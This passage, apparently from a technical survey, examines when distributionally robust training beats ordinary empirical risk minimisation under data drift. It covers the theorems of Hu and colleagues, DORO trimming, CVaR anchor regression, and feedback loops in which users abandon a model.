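A sample as small as the one in the simulation can differ greatly from the limit. For k = 2, the worst-case mean of −YZ has a standard error of about 0.12 with 100 examples, larger than the +0.08 that makes the zero vector optimal. Training also searches over all directions in five dimensions, so it can find one with a lower worst-case mean in that sample. Either effect can make the worst-case mean negative, and then the fitted weights are not zero.

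Duchi and Namkoong do not report the size of the fitted weights, so their curves can't show how much of the reversal comes from smaller weights and how much from a different boundary. One could settle this by rerunning the simulation and either scaling all four weight vectors to the same length before testing or plotting the error rate alongside the hinge loss.

With 100 examples, error rates can differ because the fitted boundaries miss the true one by different angles. When the true boundary has rotated by less than 90°, a model that located the old boundary less accurately makes more mistakes on average, since the drift is in a random direction. Past 90° it makes fewer, because knowing the old rule then reduces accuracy. If a robust model did make fewer mistakes at 150°, that could be because it had learned less from the training data.

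### Three theorems about robust classifiers

The calculation is an instance of a more general result. Hu and colleagues prove three theorems under different assumptions and conclude that robust training with f-divergence balls tends towards the classifier that is best for the training distribution.

Theorem 1 states that models rank the same by worst-case error rate as by ordinary error rate, until the worst case reaches 100%. It holds for any set of models, on the full distribution or on a sample. The proof uses the fact that the loss is always 0 or 1. Because all mistakes have the same loss, the worst-case distribution can give every wrong answer one weight and every right answer another. The worst-case error rate then depends on the model only through its ordinary error rate, and it never falls when the ordinary rate rises.

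Theorem 2 covers training with a substitute loss. It assumes that the true distribution is known, the model can be any function of the input, and the divergence is differentiable. The loss must also be classification-calibrated, which means that minimising its average leads to the most likely label for each input. The hinge and logistic losses qualify. Under these conditions, the robust model also predicts the most likely label under the training distribution, at least for inputs that keep some weight in the worst case.

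Hu and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose the robust model predicted the less likely label for some input. The worst-case distribution would then have to give that label enough extra weight to make it the more common one. But the model's loss is higher on the other label, so shifting weight there would increase the expected loss, which contradicts the assumption that this distribution was the worst case.

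The rotating simulation meets the conditions of Theorem 2 if we drop the restriction to linear scores. The best unrestricted model under ERM scores +1 on one side of θ₀'s boundary and −1 on the other, so its loss is 0 when right and 2 when wrong. Robust training returns the same model for all three values of k, because the share of wrong answers stays below half throughout each ball. For k = 2 the share reaches at most 40%, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.8, compared with 1 for the zero model. Without the restriction, ERM and robust training would therefore have identical losses at every angle, so the crossing depends on linear scores that keep growing with distance from the boundary.

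Theorem 3 is closer to practice because it applies to a finite sample and to any model that can be trained with gradients, including a deep network, provided that the loss is differentiable and the model outputs a single number. Under these conditions, any stationary point of robust training, where the gradient is zero, is also a stationary point of ERM with a *steeper* loss. A steeper loss multiplies the slope of the original loss by a weight that never falls as the loss grows.

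In the earlier example with losses of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 3.5, the worst-case weight on a loss ℓ was 1 + 0.243(ℓ − 1) for k = 2 and ρ = 0.05. Multiplying the slope of the loss by this weight and integrating gives a new loss of about 0.757ℓ + 0.121ℓ². A loss of 0.5 now counts as 0.41 and a loss of 3.5 as 4.14. Training by ERM on this new loss would have the same stationary point as robust training on the old one.

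For a convex loss that depends only on the label times the score, the steeper loss is also classification-calibrated if examples on the boundary keep a positive weight. This condition always holds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives every example some weight, but it can fail for other divergences. When CVaR training returns the zero vector, the threshold has risen to 1, which is the hinge loss of an example on the boundary.

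Hu and colleagues infer from Theorem 3 that robust training does more harm than good in classification, since it makes the model sensitive to outliers without making its error rate robust. The theorem does not fully support this inference. Two calibrated losses lead to the same boundary when the model is flexible and the data are plentiful, but with a linear model or few data they can lead to different boundaries, and the theorem does not determine which will do better after drift.

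### Extensions of the theorems

Later papers have mostly extended these results. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that CVaR of the error rate at level α is min(1, error rate/α), the same form as the hinge-loss result above. ERM on the error rate therefore also minimises CVaR, as long as the classifier gives each input a fixed label.

Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, calls this "criterion collapse" and proves it for quantiles and several other families of tail-sensitive measures. Holland also extends Theorem 2 to some of these measures, but has to exclude CVaR because it does not depend on differences between losses below its threshold. In the simulation, for example, the lowest mean hinge loss an unrestricted model can reach is 0.2. CVaR training at α = 0.1 therefore returns a score of zero for every input, which is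 optimal for CVaR but useless for classification.

Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, study how many examples are needed to guarantee a given worst-case error rate. Theorem 1 makes a special algorithm unnecessary, but this guarantee takes more examples than the same guarantee on the ordinary error rate. For k = 2 and ρ = 0.5, an ordinary error rate of 0.01% becomes about 1% in the worst case. If some model in the class is perfect, the number of examples needed for a worst-case error of ε grows like 1/ε² for k = 2 and 1/ε³ for k = 1.5, compared with 1/ε for the ordinary error rate. ERM achieves these rates up to logarithmic factors.

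For very large models, the difference between the two methods can disappear even in the training loss itself. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, study all methods that repeatedly reweight training examples, including most forms of robust training. They take a linear model with more parameters than examples, linearly independent inputs and squared loss. Each gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the model's parameters, and only one such combination fits every label exactly. Any method that brings the training loss to zero therefore ends at the same model, however it weighted the examples.

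They illustrate this with six images of digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, fixed reweighting and robust training over groups all converged to the same weights. They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks, and show that a penalty on the weights matters only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. The rotating simulation is outside this regime. It has 100 examples, five features and flipped labels, so no linear model is likely to fit every example, and high losses remain for the worst-case weights to act on.

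*Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) qualifies the negative conclusion. It shows that, with a carefully designed weight function, weighted ERM can have a tighter error bound than plain ERM in selected regions of the data, in particular where the labels are most predictable. This is consistent with the result of Zhai and colleagues, who compare the models that training ends with. The bound applies to the original distribution, so it does not directly support reweighting as a defence against drift.

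Holland trained neural networks on four image datasets with five criteria, including CVaR and robust training with k = 2, and picked the setting of each that gave the highest validation accuracy. On two of the datasets, the best setting for robust training had a radius of zero in all five runs, which makes it ERM. Test accuracy was essentially the same for all five criteria, but the average test loss and the size of the weights varied widely. Two methods that stop the training loss from falling too far below a target had much lower test losses than the others, and one of them also had small weights, so robust training is apparently not the best tool even for preventing overconfidence.

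### Where robust training can still gain

Theorem 1 depends on three conditions: performance is measured by error rate, the predictions are deterministic labels, and the ball allows any reweighting of individual examples. Robust training can have an advantage when one of these conditions fails, or when the model is restricted, since Theorem 2 assumes an unrestricted model.

In some applications, the confidence of a mistake matters. A lender who sets the size of a loan by the model's score loses more on a confident error than on a less confident one. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) treats confident misjudgments as the main risk in high-stakes classification and proposes a training method to control them. In such cases, the lower hinge losses in the table are a benefit, though rescaling the ERM weights would provide the same benefit.

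Restricting the model can also make robust training choose a different boundary. Holland gives an example with only two candidate classifiers, which always give opposite answers. Suppose 90% of the data lie close to the boundary, where the first classifier is right, and 10% lie twice as far away, where the second is right. With the logistic loss, the first classifier has a loss of 0.13 on the common examples and 4.02 on the rare ones. The second has 2.13 on the common examples and 0.02 on the rare ones. The first therefore has a much lower mean loss but a higher maximum loss. For k = 2, robust training switches to the second classifier at a radius of about 0.95, which raises its error rate on today's data from 10% to 90%. The switch would lower the error rate only if the rare examples came to outnumber the common ones.

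Theorems 1 to 3 also no longer hold when all examples in a group share one weight, which is the remedy Hu and colleagues tested. For a small radius and the Pearson divergence, the worst-case error rate becomes the ordinary error rate plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the error rate across groups. A classifier with a slightly higher average error can then have a lower worst-case error rate if its errors vary less across groups. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping examples by class, or by the time and place of collection, assuming that examples collected together will change together.

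*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) constrains the ambiguity set differently. It combines many simple base rules into one classifier, uses the same rules to define which distributions count as similar to the training data, and minimises the worst-case error rate directly. Theorem 1 does not cover Wasserstein balls either. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) shows that the classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate over such a ball is the one that maximises a CVaR of the examples' distances from misclassification. Two classifiers with equal error rates can differ in those distances, so their worst-case error rates can differ too.

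Another option is to randomise the predictions. Zhai and colleagues (2021) consider five classifiers that are each right on 90% of the examples, with at least four of the five right on every example. Each classifier alone has a CVaR of 1 at level 0.1, because it is wrong on all of its worst tenth of the examples. Picking one of the five at random for each prediction lowers the CVaR to 0.2. The average accuracy is still 90%, so the gain comes entirely from spreading the mistakes more evenly.

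Regression, the prediction of a number, is the clearest exception. The training loss is usually also the loss that matters in use, so minimising its worst case directly targets the right quantity. Duchi and Namkoong simulate an outcome that depends on five features, where the effect of the first feature is larger by 1 in the 5% of cases where that feature is highest. ERM fits the common cases and does poorly on the rare ones. The ideal robust model would add half of the extra effect everywhere, so that both groups have equal error. With 2,000 training examples, a larger radius reduced the 90th-percentile loss but slightly raised the mean loss.

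That gain depends on the linear model being wrong for some of the data. Duchi and Namkoong also show that if a linear model is correct and the noise is symmetric with a single peak, the true coefficients minimise both the average squared loss and the worst-case loss. With unlimited data, ERM and robust training then return the same model, even in regression. When the model doesn't fit all of the data, robust training changes the predictions, not just their confidence. Hu and colleagues warn that it can make regression extremely sensitive to outliers, so the data need careful checking first.

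## Tail losses on digits, crime rates and court records

Robust training can change a model's predictions when the model can't fit all of its data. Duchi and Namkoong looked for benefits from this in real data on digits, crime rates and dog breeds. Their tests concern rare groups and hard cases, and the rule linking inputs to labels never changes, so the tests provide little direct evidence about drift. They do show what robust training does with the examples that a model handles worst.

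### Typed digits among handwritten ones

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, about 6,000 per digit. Duchi and Namkoong replaced up to 600 images of each digit with typed ones in various fonts, so typed digits made up 0 to 10% of the training data. Nothing in the data marked an image as typed. A small neural network converted each image into 4,509 numbers, from which a linear classifier predicted the digit. Duchi and Namkoong trained the classifier by ERM and by robust training with k = 2, and tested it on handwritten and typed digits separately. The table gives error rates on typed digits, in percent, with a radius of 50 for robust training.

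| Typed share in training | All digits, ERM | All digits, robust | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, robust | Digit 6, ERM | Digit 6, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 | 35.63 | 38.39 |
| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 | 21.06 | 14.27 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 | 7.97 | 7.97 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 | 1.77 | 0.39 |

When typed digits made up 10% of the training data, robust training reduced the error on them from 2.1% to 0.61%. It raised the error on handwritten digits by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, and that error stayed below 1%. With no typed digits in training, the overall gain was only 0.6 percentage points, and the error on digit 6 rose. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that the effects are sometimes weak because typed digits differ from the worst case that the method optimises for.

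The radius determines when the guarantee applies. With k = 2 and a radius of 50, the mean squared weight can be as high as 101, so the worst-case distribution can put all its weight on any 1% of the training data. The ball therefore contains the all-typed distribution if typed digits make up at least 1% of the training images. If there are no typed digits, reweighting cannot produce any, so the guarantee does not cover them.

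Raising the share of typed images from 0 to 0.1% added six images per digit, or 60 in total. This reduced ERM's error by 5.2 points, about nine times the improvement from robust training at 0%.

A typed 6 has the same correct label as a handwritten 6. Under concept drift, the correct label for some images would change, and giving rare examples extra weight would help only if those examples already had the new label.

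### Crime rates and dog breeds

The crime experiment used records of 2,118 communities, each described by 122 attributes, to predict the rate of violent crime. Duchi and Namkoong split the records at random 50 times into 1,800 communities for training and 318 for testing. They fitted linear models with absolute error as the loss, and compared robust training (k = 2) with ERM under lasso, ridge and elastic net limits on the size of the coefficients.

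The robust models had a similar or slightly higher median loss and a much smaller maximum loss. As the radius grew from 0.001 to 10, the median rose slowly and the maximum fell. Duchi and Namkoong present these results as plots and don't give numbers for the trade-off. Still, the results fit the expectation that robust training does better in regression than in classification. The test communities came from the same distribution as the training communities, so these results concern in-distribution tail losses.

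Duchi and Namkoong's last dataset has 20,580 photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. They counted an answer as right if the correct breed was among the classifier's five best guesses. Robust training raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17%. It also raised the average over all breeds from 28% to 38%, even though the method is supposed to give up average performance for the tail. They conjecture that robust training prevented overfitting, as a penalty on the classifier's weights would. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain on hard breeds came from the protection against reweighting of the data.

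A simulation also tested a way to choose k and the radius using a little outside data. The relationship between inputs and outcome varied along a line, with a common group at one end and a group absent from training at the other. The settings were chosen for their performance on 100 extra examples from halfway along the line. The resulting model did well on the unseen group and lost little average performance. A lender could try the same with a small batch of recent loans, but it would work only if later loans kept drifting in the same direction.

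### Why the tail takes more data

For losses with an upper limit, the earlier square-root and cube-root rates are both cases of a general formula that Duchi and Namkoong prove:

$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The reason for the slow rate at small k is that rare events count for much more in the worst case than in the average.

Suppose the loss is 1 with probability 0.0001 and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is 0.0001. With a radius of 0.5, the worst-case loss is about 0.0016 for k = 4, 0.010 for k = 2 and 0.026 for k = 1.5. In general, an event with a small probability p contributes to the worst-case loss in proportion to p^(1/k*), which is the square root of p for k = 2 and its cube root for k = 1.5.

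A sample of n examples will often contain no event whose probability is below 1/n. Missing such an event makes the estimate of the worst-case loss wrong by about n^(−1/k*). Ordinary sampling error shrinks like n^(−1/2), and the larger of the two errors sets the rate of convergence. For k of 2 or more, the sampling error is at least as large, so tail training does not slow convergence. For k = 1.5, the error from missed events is larger.

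With 5,000 examples, the chance of seeing no event in this case is about 61%, and the estimated worst-case loss for k = 2 is then 0. If the event occurs once, the estimate rises to 0.0143. The true value of 0.0101 lies between the two, and no sample of this size can produce an estimate close to it. The estimated average rises only from 0 to 0.0002.

Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, uses a two-outcome example like this one to show that some ambiguity sets are harder still. If the divergence grows no faster than the weight itself when weights are large, as with total variation or the Hellinger distance, the worst-case loss stays above a fixed amount however rare the event is, so no sample size is enough for every distribution. For the Cressie–Read divergences with k above 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and CVaR, Li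 gives sample sizes that hold for every distribution of bounded losses.

Aigner-Horev and colleagues find the same pattern for error rates when no model in the class is perfect. The number of examples needed to come within ε of the best worst-case error rate grows like 1/ε² for k = 2, as it does for the ordinary error rate, and like 1/ε³ for k = 1.5. A larger radius also requires more examples. At k = 1.5 and high accuracy, doubling it requires about four times as many.

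CVaR training has a more obvious drawback, because it uses only the worst examples. At level 0.05, only 50 of 1,000 loans determine the fit, and a few of them can easily be errors or accidents.

### Fits that depend on one observation

The rates above assume that losses have an upper limit. Insurance claims and financial losses often don't, and a few enormous values can dominate their average. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study CVaR training for such heavy-tailed losses. They assume only that the average of the loss raised to the power 1 + λ is finite, for some λ between 0 and 1. The fitted model's CVaR then exceeds the best possible CVaR by an amount of order

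$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\, n^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)},$$

again up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better in general. At λ = 1, where the variance is finite, halving this excess takes four times as many examples. At λ = 0.5 it takes eight times as many. The factor 1/α means that going from the worst tenth of examples to the worst hundredth multiplies the limit by ten.

Mulumudi and colleagues also ask how stable the choice of model is. They construct a case with two candidate models, one with a lower true CVaR than the other, in which changing a single observation can reverse the choice that CVaR training makes. The probability of drawing a dataset where this can happen is at least of order n^(−λ), ignoring logarithmic factors. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times as much data reduces this bound only about tenfold.

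The claim that ERM doesn't share this weakness of CVaR seems too strong. If the chance of a loss above z falls like z^(−(1+λ)), the chance that one of n losses exceeds n is also about n^(−λ). A loss of that size shifts the average by at least 1, so ERM's choice between two close models can flip too. CVaR is more exposed because it divides the same loss by αn instead of n. By this rough count, a shift of a given size is about 32 times as likely with CVaR as with ERM at α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5.

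A different instability comes from the threshold η, above which losses count towards CVaR. Suppose 80 of 100 losses are 0.1 and the other 20 are 2. At level 0.2, any threshold between 0.1 and 2 gives the same CVaR of 2. If one of the large losses falls to 0.1, the best threshold drops to 0.1, and if one of the small losses increases to 2, the best threshold rises to 2. CVaR changes by less than 5% in both cases. But the threshold determines which examples affect the fit, and Mulumudi and colleagues show that the fitted parameters can become very sensitive when few losses lie near it. More data doesn't help if the underlying loss distribution has the same gap.

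### Court records with and without the hardest cases

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) show in *DORO* how much a few hard examples can matter in practice. They trained a two-layer neural network on 5,049 records of criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years. They used ERM, CVaR training and robust training with k = 2, which they call chi-squared training, and measured accuracy on average and on the worst of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex.

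On the original records, both robust methods were less accurate than ERM on both measures, and their test accuracy jumped up and down during training. Both methods' losses fell steadily throughout, so the optimisation itself was working.

Zhai and colleagues then trained a model by ERM and deleted the 200 records with the highest loss. They repeated this with a new model on the remaining records until they had deleted 1,000. On the 4,049 records left, CVaR and chi-squared training became accurate and stable. Finally, they flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned set at random. ERM's performance fell slightly, while both robust methods became unstable again and much less accurate.

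The label flips are convincing evidence that wrong labels harm robust training more than ERM. The deletions are harder to interpret. They removed a fifth of the training data, and ERM was right on only about 69% of test records, so the deleted records may include most of its mistakes. Reoffending is hard to predict, and many of these records may be correct records of people who behaved unexpectedly. Deleting them makes the training data easier to fit even if their labels were correct.

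### Trimming before reweighting

Zhai and colleagues propose DORO, a method that discards the highest losses and then applies robust training to the rest. They assume that a share ε of the training data comes from an arbitrary source of outliers and the remainder from the clean distribution. For each model, DORO finds the most favourable data set that could remain after removing a share ε, following the approach of classical robust statistics, and then takes the worst case over the ball around that set to guard against future changes, as robust training does.

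In practice, each training step works on a small batch of examples:

1. Compute the loss of the current model on every example in the batch.
2. Sort the losses and set aside the highest share ε.
3. Find the threshold η that gives the worst-case loss of the remaining examples.
4. Change the model's parameters to reduce that loss, and go on to the next batch.

Since the losses are recalculated each time, an example set aside early in training can count again later.

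For the five losses 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 3.5 from the earlier example, with k = 2 and a radius of 0.5, robust training gives the largest loss a weight of 2.92, and the worst-case mean is 2.30. If ε is 0.2, DORO drops the largest loss and reweights the other four. Their weights become about 0.10, 0.10, 1.30 and 2.51, and the worst-case mean falls to 0.79. Most of the weight is now on the example with a loss of 1, which the model gets moderately wrong.

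Zhai and colleagues also tested DORO on celebrity photographs and on online comments labelled as toxic or not, with 16 overlapping groups in each. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

| Method | Court records | Photographs | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
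| Chi-squared with trimming | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

Trimming helped in every column. On the court records, however, DORO beat ERM by only 0.3 to 0.4 points, so most of trimming's gain there came from undoing the harm done by robust training. On the photographs, plain CVaR training already improved the worst group by 12.5 points, but average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.8%. On the comments, plain CVaR had a wide 95% interval of ±4.4 points.

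These figures are also favourable to the robust methods because Zhai and colleagues chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels in the validation data. They tried several ways to choose without such labels and found none satisfactory. On the photographs, worst-group accuracy rose as the trimmed share, ε, increased to 0.5%, and then fell.

### Labels made under an old rule

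Suppose a lender's records span a rule change that turned the true boundary by 30°. The old and new rules disagree on one in six applicants. If 20% of the records predate the change, a sixth of those, or 3.3% of all records, now have the wrong label. If there is no other label noise, and a model has learned the new rule and scores every applicant +1 or −1, only these mislabelled records have a positive loss.

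With k = 2 and a radius of 0.5, robust training gives each outdated record a weight of about 6.4, so the outdated records together make up 21% of the worst-case distribution. Among the applicants on whom the two rules disagree, the old labels have twice the total weight of the new ones, even though the new labels are four times as common in the data. An unrestricted model would still predict the new labels, because the mistakes make up less than half of the worst-case distribution. With a linear model, robust training may turn the boundary back towards the old rule or shrink the model's scores.

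If the proportions are reversed, so that 80% of the records predate the change and 20% follow it, a model that has learned the old rule will have high losses on the recent records. Robust training gives these records the same weight of 6.4, which is what the lender would want, since future applicants will follow the new rule. Trimming 3.3% of the data would help in the first case, but here it would delete the records that show the rule has changed.

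The losses are identical in the two cases, so only the dates on the records distinguish one case from the other. ERM, robust training and DORO don't use the dates. None of the experiments above tested outdated labels, and the random flips on the court records are an imperfect substitute. Outdated labels cluster among people on whom the old and new rules disagree, so a linear model can fit them by moving its boundary. It can't fit random flips this way because they occur among all kinds of people.

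### Guarantees for contaminated records

If outdated labels are a small minority, a lender can treat them as contamination. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) gives a guarantee for training on such records. It assumes that an adversary inspects a clean sample and replaces a share ε of it with arbitrary data. The goal is still to do well in the worst case over a Wasserstein ball around the clean distribution.

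They object that DORO's theory concerns the best possible solution, while nobody has shown that its algorithm comes close to it. They also criticise an earlier proposal that puts the outliers inside the ambiguity set. When the radius for later shifts goes to zero, that proposal becomes a form of CVaR, with all the weight on the share 1 − ε of examples with the highest losses. Contaminated records call for trimming, which does the opposite and keeps the share with the lowest losses.

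Li and colleagues handle the two problems separately. They use a linear model, a loss such as the hinge or logistic loss, and a Wasserstein ball in which only inputs move. The penalty the ball adds to ERM doesn't depend on the data, so bad records can do harm only through the average loss. Their algorithm repeatedly estimates the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by a number that reflects the slope of its loss. Instead of the ordinary average, it uses an estimate from robust statistics that stays close to the clean average even if a share ε of the points is arbitrary.

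The resulting worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times √ε, where ε is the contaminated fraction of the data. Quadrupling ε therefore doubles this bound. With 3.3% outdated labels, √ε is about 0.18. The constant depends on the size of the best weights, the spread of the inputs and the steepness of the loss. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by ε.

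Mulumudi and colleagues obtain the same √ε for CVaR when the losses have finite variance. Their method splits the data into blocks, caps the largest losses, averages within each block and takes the median of the averages. They note that the method isn't practical with many features, whereas Li and colleagues' algorithm runs efficiently.

Both guarantees require someone to decide which distribution is clean. If most of the records follow the old rule, the method treats the old rule as clean and protects the model from the new one. The Wasserstein ball of Li and colleagues covers future concept drift only as far as moving the inputs can imitate a rotated boundary.

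### Guarding against rare shifts seen in training

Records often come with a hospital, region or month attached, and a method can use these labels to separate a real shift from noise. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) does this for linear regression, treating each hospital, region or month as an environment. A model's average squared error in environment e is μₑ² + σₑ², where μₑ is its average error there and σₑ² is the variance of its errors. A large μₑ² means the predictions are too high or too low on average, which suggests a shift, while a large σₑ² may only mean that the outcomes are noisy.

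An older method, anchor regression, puts an extra penalty γ on the average of μₑ² over all environments. Londschien replaces this average with CVaR, so that the penalty falls on the environments with the largest shifts:

$$\min_b \;\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mu_e(b)^2\big),$$

where b is the vector of coefficients and wₑ is the share of the data from environment e. Noise enters only through its average, so a noisy environment gets no extra weight for being noisy.

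Londschien illustrates the method with two inputs and two kinds of environment. Hidden factors affect both the inputs and the outcome. In the common kind of environment, which has 90% of the data, the first input shifts by 1 in either direction and the noise in the outcome has variance 2. In the rare kind, which has 10%, the second input shifts by 3 in either direction and the noise has variance 1.

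Anchor regression protects against a set of shifts whose shape depends on the average squared shift in each direction. Here that average is 0.9 in both directions (0.9 × 1² and 0.1 × 3²), so the set is a circle of radius √(0.9γ). Covering the rare shift of 3 requires γ = 10. The circle then also covers shifts of 3 in the first direction, where the data contain none larger than 1. CVaR anchor regression with α = 0.1 and γ = 1 instead protects against a diamond-shaped set of shifts, which extends to 1 in the first direction and to 3 in the second.

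The best coefficients in this example can be worked out by hand, and they give these average squared errors.

| Method | Coefficients | Error, common kind | Error, rare kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.34, 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Lowest worst-environment error | 0.34, 0.35 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 0.09, 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, α = 0.1, γ = 1 | 0.41, 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

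Minimising the largest error over the environments gives almost the same model as ERM. The common kind of environment already has the larger error because of its noise, so this objective gives little weight to the rare shift. CVaR anchor regression has a lower error than anchor regression on both kinds of environment, but a higher error than ERM on the common kind.

Unlike the typed digits, this example involves concept drift. Because of the hidden factors, the expected outcome for given inputs changes with the shift. When the second input shifts up by 3, the expected outcome for the same inputs falls by 1.5. The protection covers only shifts in the diamond. A shift of 2 in both inputs lies outside the diamond but inside the circle of anchor regression, and anchor regression has the lower error there. A broad penalty can be the better choice if drift goes in a direction not seen in any past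 environment.

Estimating the tail also adds variance here. If an environment has few examples, chance alone can make its average error look large. With 10 examples and an error variance of 2, chance adds 0.2 to the expected value of μₑ², and CVaR may select the environment for that reason. When the shifts follow a bell-shaped distribution, the CVaR version has no advantage to offset the extra variance, since anchor regression with a larger γ gives the same model with unlimited data. In Londschien's three simulations with other kinds of shift or a misspecified model, a smaller α reduced the typical error once there were at least 1,000 training examples.

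Londschien also tested the method on a real change over time. The models learned to predict New York taxi fares from about six million trips in July 2019, with 261 pickup zones as environments. The test used 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones, weighted by trips, at a similar overall average error. This held for linear models, boosted decision trees and neural networks. But Londschien matched the models by their average error in April 2020, and an analyst choosing α and γ in July 2019 would not have had those data.

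## When users leave: drift that the model itself causes

A deployed model can also cause drift itself, for example by driving away some of its users. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) gives the example of a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes on a minority accent. Some speakers with that accent stop using it, so the next version learns from the users who remain and serves the minority even worse. The paper shows that repeated ERM can start this feedback loop even when the model is initially fair, and that robust training can prevent it.

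### Users who stay or leave according to their loss

Suppose each user belongs to a group g, and each group has its own fixed distribution of examples, P_g. In round t, group g has N_g users, and their expected loss under the current model is R_g(θ_t). A retention function ν converts this loss into the fraction of users who stay, and b_g new users join in every round:

$$N_g^{(t+1)} = N_g^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_g(\theta_t)\big) + b_g.$$

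The developer then refits the model on data from the remaining users, without knowing which group each belongs to. A higher loss always means lower retention. If the retention rate is ν(R) = 1 − R and the loss is the error rate, a group with a 20% error rate loses a fifth of its users each round. ERM weights each group by its share of the data, so a group that shrinks has less influence on the next model.

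### Two groups over twenty rounds

One example in the paper has no inputs. The model is a single number θ, every outcome in one group is +1, every outcome in the other is −1, and the loss is squared error. A group with average loss R keeps a fraction e^(−R) of its users. ERM returns the average outcome, which is 0 if the groups are equally large. Both groups then have a loss of 1 and keep 37% of their users.

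Suppose 1,000 new users join each group every round, and the groups start with 1,800 and 1,200 users. ERM sets θ to 0.2, so the majority has a loss of 0.64 and keeps 53% of its users, while the minority has a loss of 1.44 and keeps 24%. The table shows the expected user numbers from there.

| Round | Majority users, ERM | Minority users, ERM | Minority share, ERM | Minority loss, ERM | Minority share, robust |
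|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 40.0% | 1.44 | 40.0% |
| 1 | 1,949 | 1,284 | 39.7% | 1.45 | 46.4% |
| 2 | 2,037 | 1,300 | 39.0% | 1.49 | 48.7% |
| 5 | 2,267 | 1,260 | 35.7% | 1.65 | 49.9% |
| 10 | 2,893 | 1,170 | 28.8% | 2.03 | 50.0% |
| 20 | 6,013 | 1,064 | 15.0% | 2.89 | 50.0% |

The last column assumes an ambiguity set that includes an even mix of the two groups. On that mix, the expected loss is 1 + θ², so the robust model is θ = 0. This model gives both groups a loss of 1, and the initial imbalance shrinks by a factor of e each round.

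Under ERM, the minority never disappears, because newcomers keep arriving, but by round 20 only about 6% of its users stay for another round. The majority's loss approaches zero and its numbers grow without limit, so the minority's share of users tends to zero.

ERM looks better than robust training by the usual measures of average loss and user numbers. By round 20, its average loss on current users has fallen from 0.96 to 0.51, compared with 1.00 for the robust model, and ERM has 7,077 users to the robust model's 3,164. A developer who watched only these two measures would see no problem.

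### When an even split is unstable

If the groups start equal, ERM keeps them equal apart from random fluctuations. Suppose a small fluctuation moves d users from one group to the other at the equilibrium of 1,582 users each. Retention alone would cut the larger group's surplus to d/e. But θ also moves towards that group, which lowers its loss and keeps about 2d/e more of its users. The surplus after one round is therefore about 3d/e, or 1.10d, so the imbalance grows by about 10% a round.

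For K groups of equal size with equal loss R, and a strongly convex loss, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the even split is unstable if

$$\text{largest eigenvalue of } \nabla L\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L^\top \;>\; \frac{K\,(1-\nu(R))}{-\nu'(R)}.$$

The rows of ∇L are the gradients of the groups' losses at the fitted model, and H is the curvature of the average loss. The left side measures how much a small change in the mix of users affects the groups' losses. The right side is small when retention is high or very sensitive to loss. In the example, the gradients are 2 and −2 and the curvature is 2, so the left side is 4. This exceeds the right side, which is 2(e − 1), or about 3.44, so the split is unstable.

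The spiral can weaken when users leave more readily. With retention e^(−cR), the imbalance is multiplied by (1 + 2c)e^(−c) each round, a factor that peaks at 1.21 for c = 0.5 and falls below 1 once c exceeds about 1.26. At high c few users stay, so most of the data comes from newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers.

If the loss is absolute error instead of squared error, ERM returns the median, which is the larger group's value whenever the groups differ in size. No retention function can then make the even split stable.

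### Why reweighting fits this kind of drift

Every future population in this model consists of the same groups in new proportions, so it is a reweighting of the present one. The ball must be large enough to contain these reweightings. If the whole population turns into a group that had share p of the data, no example gets more than 1/p times its original weight. The mean squared weight is then at most 1/p, and the variance of the weights is at most 1/p − 1.

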